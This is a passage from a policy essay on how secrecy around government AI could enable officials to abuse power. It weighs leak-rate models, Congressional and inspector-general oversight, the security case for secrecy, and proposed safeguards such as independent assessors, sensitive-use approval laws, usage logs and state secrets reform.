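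The true leak rate could be higher. Hagen also objected that Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as PRISM insiders, although most of them probably knew nothing about it. Grimes did this deliberately, to be generous to the secret-keepers. If only 1,000 people had known, the same method would give a leak rate 30 times higher, and a secret shared by 100 insiders would have about a 6% chance of exposure in five years instead of 0.2%.

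The model also assumes that all insiders are equally likely to expose wrongdoing. An official who replaced most of a staff with AI would keep the people he trusted, who would be less likely to talk than the average employee. On the other hand, 10,000 people who each see a fragment of a program may not realize anything is wrong, while a team of 100 that runs all of it would know what to report.

Finally, a leak may change nothing. Hagen points out that people often dismiss a confession or a rumor, and that many conspirators need secrecy only until they have what they want. For example, if officials used AI to monitor an opposition party, a leak two years after the election would embarrass them but would not change the result. So the model supports only the conclusion that fewer insiders mean fewer chances of exposure. It doesn't show how many insiders would make a program safe from abuse.

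### Could people outside the program still find out?

Congressional committees and inspectors general have legal rights to much of what agencies hide from the public. Deeks adds less obvious observers, including foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies. They often have information or equipment that the federal government needs, which gives them some influence over its behavior. At a March 2026 lecture described in Handrinos (2026), *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, she said none of them provides complete oversight but "they can sometimes see behind a curtain of secrecy".

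Access to an AI program is less useful to overseers if nobody can explain how it works. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether AI helped write an intelligence report or what made a weapon fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate, even if they have a legal right to the information.

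The executive's control over clearances makes this worse. A president can't choose who sits on the intelligence committees, but the executive largely chooses which engineers see a classified system, and those are the people who could explain it to the committees. Suppose a model that ranks surveillance targets starts ranking journalists higher. A senator shown only the overall accuracy figures would see nothing wrong. An engineer with access to the rankings might notice within a day, but she depends on the agency for her clearance.

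Patel doubts that companies will act as a check, because they have pushed hard for the government to adopt their products and warned against regulation. They might also misstate how reliable their systems are. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can refuse, but that it can face serious consequences for doing so. Public opinion can also act as a check when people know what to object to. Patel notes that Deeks found two cases in which public pushback made agencies change their plans for AI.

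Secrecy alone would not give the officials running an AI program more power, because they would still face elections, judges, state governments and a Congress that controls their budget. To overcome these checks, they would need a large advantage over everyone else, which is why *AI-Enabled Coups* emphasizes exclusive access. Today the government buys most of its advanced AI from companies that sell similar models to the public. A classified version may have secret data and fewer restrictions, but it is unlikely to be far more capable than what a newspaper or an opposition party can use. The White House's voluntary review gives the government up to 30 days of early access, which is a small advantage as long as the public release follows.

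This would change if the government developed the best AI itself and kept it secret. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as high for a US National Project and medium for today's arrangement. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they fit the argument here, since a national project would have exclusive access to the best AI and would classify nearly everything it learned.

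### The security case for secrecy

Barnett and Scher also give one of the clearest reasons to keep powerful AI secret. They rate the risk of misuse as low for a national project and high for today's arrangement. A central project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and limit who gets the technology. They expect that if companies keep releasing more capable open models, malicious people will use some of them, for instance to develop biological weapons. They doubt that better defenses would prevent this, because some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against.

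Openness could also help people who want to seize power. If anyone can download a model that plans cyberattacks or tracks dissidents, so can a foreign secret police force or an ambitious governor or general. A government that stole the weights of an American company's model would get the same abilities without oversight from American courts or inspectors. Publishing a dangerous finding, such as a new way to break encryption, would give it to everyone at once. Releasing everything would therefore end one group's exclusive access but would not prevent abuse, because others would have the same tools.

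Good security can protect against insiders as well as spies. Access limits and detailed logs make it harder for one official, or one executive at an AI company, to run a model for private purposes. But this works only if someone other than that person's allies reads the logs.

Oversight doesn't require publication, because the people doing it can have clearances. Deeks wants more reporting to Congress, including on offensive cyber operations, a subject that stays largely classified. An intelligence committee can question an agency about a secret system without telling the system's targets how to evade it. Supporters of secrecy can fairly say that a smaller group can replace public oversight and see more detail than the public ever would. How well this works depends on whether the overseers understand the system and are willing to confront the president. Deeks thinks that Congress has too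 few staff and too little expertise, and that politics hinders its oversight.

It would also be hard to develop the most advanced AI in complete secrecy. Barnett and Scher think countries can probably see much of what rival projects are doing, because training frontier models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A data center with that many chips needs land, power and construction workers, and it shows up in satellite photographs. A secret national project would therefore attract attention from other governments, and probably from reporters and members of Congress.

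The size of the data centers needed to train AI models makes secret development difficult, but it does little to expose secret misuse. Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, and officials need much less computing power to use a finished model than to train one. Someone could monitor a few thousand political opponents on rented machines in an ordinary commercial data center.

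Companies know a good deal about what they supply, and their engineers could refuse to build something plainly unlawful. But most AI models are general tools, and analysts can use the same one to summarize foreign news or to compile files on American protesters. A company that installs a model on an agency's classified network may never see what analysts ask it.

Most of the security case for secrecy concerns research secrets, while most of the worry about power concerns how officials use AI. Some records raise both concerns. Publishing a list of surveillance targets, for example, could help a suspect escape, but it could also show that officials were targeting their critics. An inspector with a security clearance should see such records even though the public can't.

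### Safeguards and what they would cost

Most of the proposed safeguards would leave technical secrets in place but change who can check on their use. O'Keefe, Deeks and Patel deal mainly with the government's own AI, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) deals with the White House's secret reviews of companies' models.

| Safeguard | Proposer | How it would work | Main cost |
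|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and independent assessors | Federation of American Scientists | Research centers assess the government's tests, and a civilian agency publishes criteria for trusted partners | Slower and more expensive reviews |
| Law on blocking models | Rozenshtein | Congress sets the standards and the procedure | A lasting government power over releases |
| Approval of sensitive government uses | O'Keefe | Agencies may not use AI for listed purposes until Congress approves a specific system | Gridlock could deny agencies useful tools |
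| Cleared technical staff for Congress | O'Keefe; Deeks | Permanent experts advise members on AI | Salaries, and more people who know secrets |
| Time limits on secrecy | A bipartisan commission in 1997 | Secrets expire unless an agency renews them | Constant reviews, and some premature releases |
| Public records of AI use | Patel | Agencies publish summaries of their high-impact systems | Detailed summaries could help targets |
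| Reform of the state secrets privilege | Elsea and Liu | Judges could order unclassified substitutes for secret evidence | The government might lose cases it could have won with secret evidence |

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. It wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centers already have secure buildings and experts with security clearances, and they don't take money from the companies whose models they would assess. But they depend on the defense agencies that sponsor them, and agencies would still make the final decision, so the centers would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure. The published criteria for trusted partners would do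 more to limit favoritism, because a rejected company could compare itself with those that were accepted.

After the June 2026 export order, Rozenshtein argued that Congress must pass a law setting meaningful standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism. Such a law would constrain officials who now rely on vague powers. But it would also give a president who wanted to punish a company a clearer legal basis for trying, so the standards and the right to appeal would have to be strong.

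The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, covers part of this (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). It would give the Commerce Department's AI testing center $100 million a year and let it license independent auditors. Companies would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In July the two representatives and four cosponsors introduced its core provisions on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

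Bullock considers the draft the best federal proposal so far but would not pass it as written. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. It leaves unclear what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. It also protects whistleblowers only when they report a violation of federal law, which leaves out an engineer who reports something lawful but dangerous. A separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect that engineer. The draft is also limited as a check on concentrated power, because the provisions Bullock describes apply to AI companies and not to the agencies that use their models.

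O'Keefe's proposal deals most directly with the loss of human staff who might refuse orders. Congress would list sensitive uses, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Agencies could test AI for these uses but could not deploy it until Congress passed a law approving the particular system, its safeguards and its users. Officials and vendors who deliberately broke the rule could face criminal penalties. O'Keefe admits that relying on a Congress that struggles to pass ordinary bills is risky. Conversely, a majority loyal to the president could quickly approve an abusive system.

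Deeks suggests a lighter version modeled on the covert action law. The president would have to approve high-risk uses of AI, which would make it harder to blame a subordinate or the software. Agencies would also report to Congress. Patel sees a practical difficulty, because existing laws require notice of separate events, such as a covert operation, while an AI system on a battlefield may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to decide which decisions or kinds of error require a report.

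Any of these laws would work badly if Congress couldn't understand what agencies sent it. O'Keefe wants a research office with some shared nonpartisan staff, secure computers for examining classified systems, and separate teams for the majority and the minority, so that the minority party can get advice it trusts. Deeks would set up a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. In either case, the executive could delay or refuse the experts' clearances unless Congress also changed the clearance rules.

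The 1997 commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wanted a law requiring agencies to justify keeping any secret for more than ten years. Ten years is too long for AI, but a shorter limit for test results would let outsiders learn whether officials had told the truth about a system, though usually too late to prevent harm. An agency that reused its test questions would also have good reason to renew the secrecy each time the limit expired.

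Patel points to a precedent for releasing secrets sooner. Congress requires officials to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, to see what they can declassify. The redacted opinions have shown the public how some programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum told agencies to make a yearly list of national security AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety, but it didn't require them to publish it. Patel similarly proposes publishing unclassified summaries of the list. Congress would have to write this into law to make it last, because a president can replace a memorandum, and Trump issued his own on the subject in June 2026.

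A public list would show that a system exists but not how officials use it. In O'Keefe's example of selective prosecution, the list might show only that prosecutors have software for finding fraud. The abuse would appear in the system's logs, as a pattern in whose records it had searched. A law requiring agencies to keep such logs and let inspectors general read them would therefore do more to expose political targeting than a public list. The logs would be sensitive, since anyone who stole them could learn whom the government was investigating.

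Courts would also need those records. Elsea and Liu suggest letting a judge replace secret evidence with a summary. Since 2008, members of Congress have introduced bills called the State Secrets Protection Act that would have required judges to examine the evidence itself, but none has become law. Either change would help only people who already suspect that a secret system harmed them.

These safeguards also differ in who has to agree to them. The White House could publish its criteria for trusted partners without a new law, and each chamber of Congress could hire more technical staff for its committees. The Supreme Court could narrow the state secrets privilege, because judges created it. But a president who wanted to use AI without checks would have a strong reason to veto a law on blocking models, approving sensitive uses or keeping logs. Congress therefore has a better chance of passing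 such a law before a president comes to depend on the systems it would restrict.
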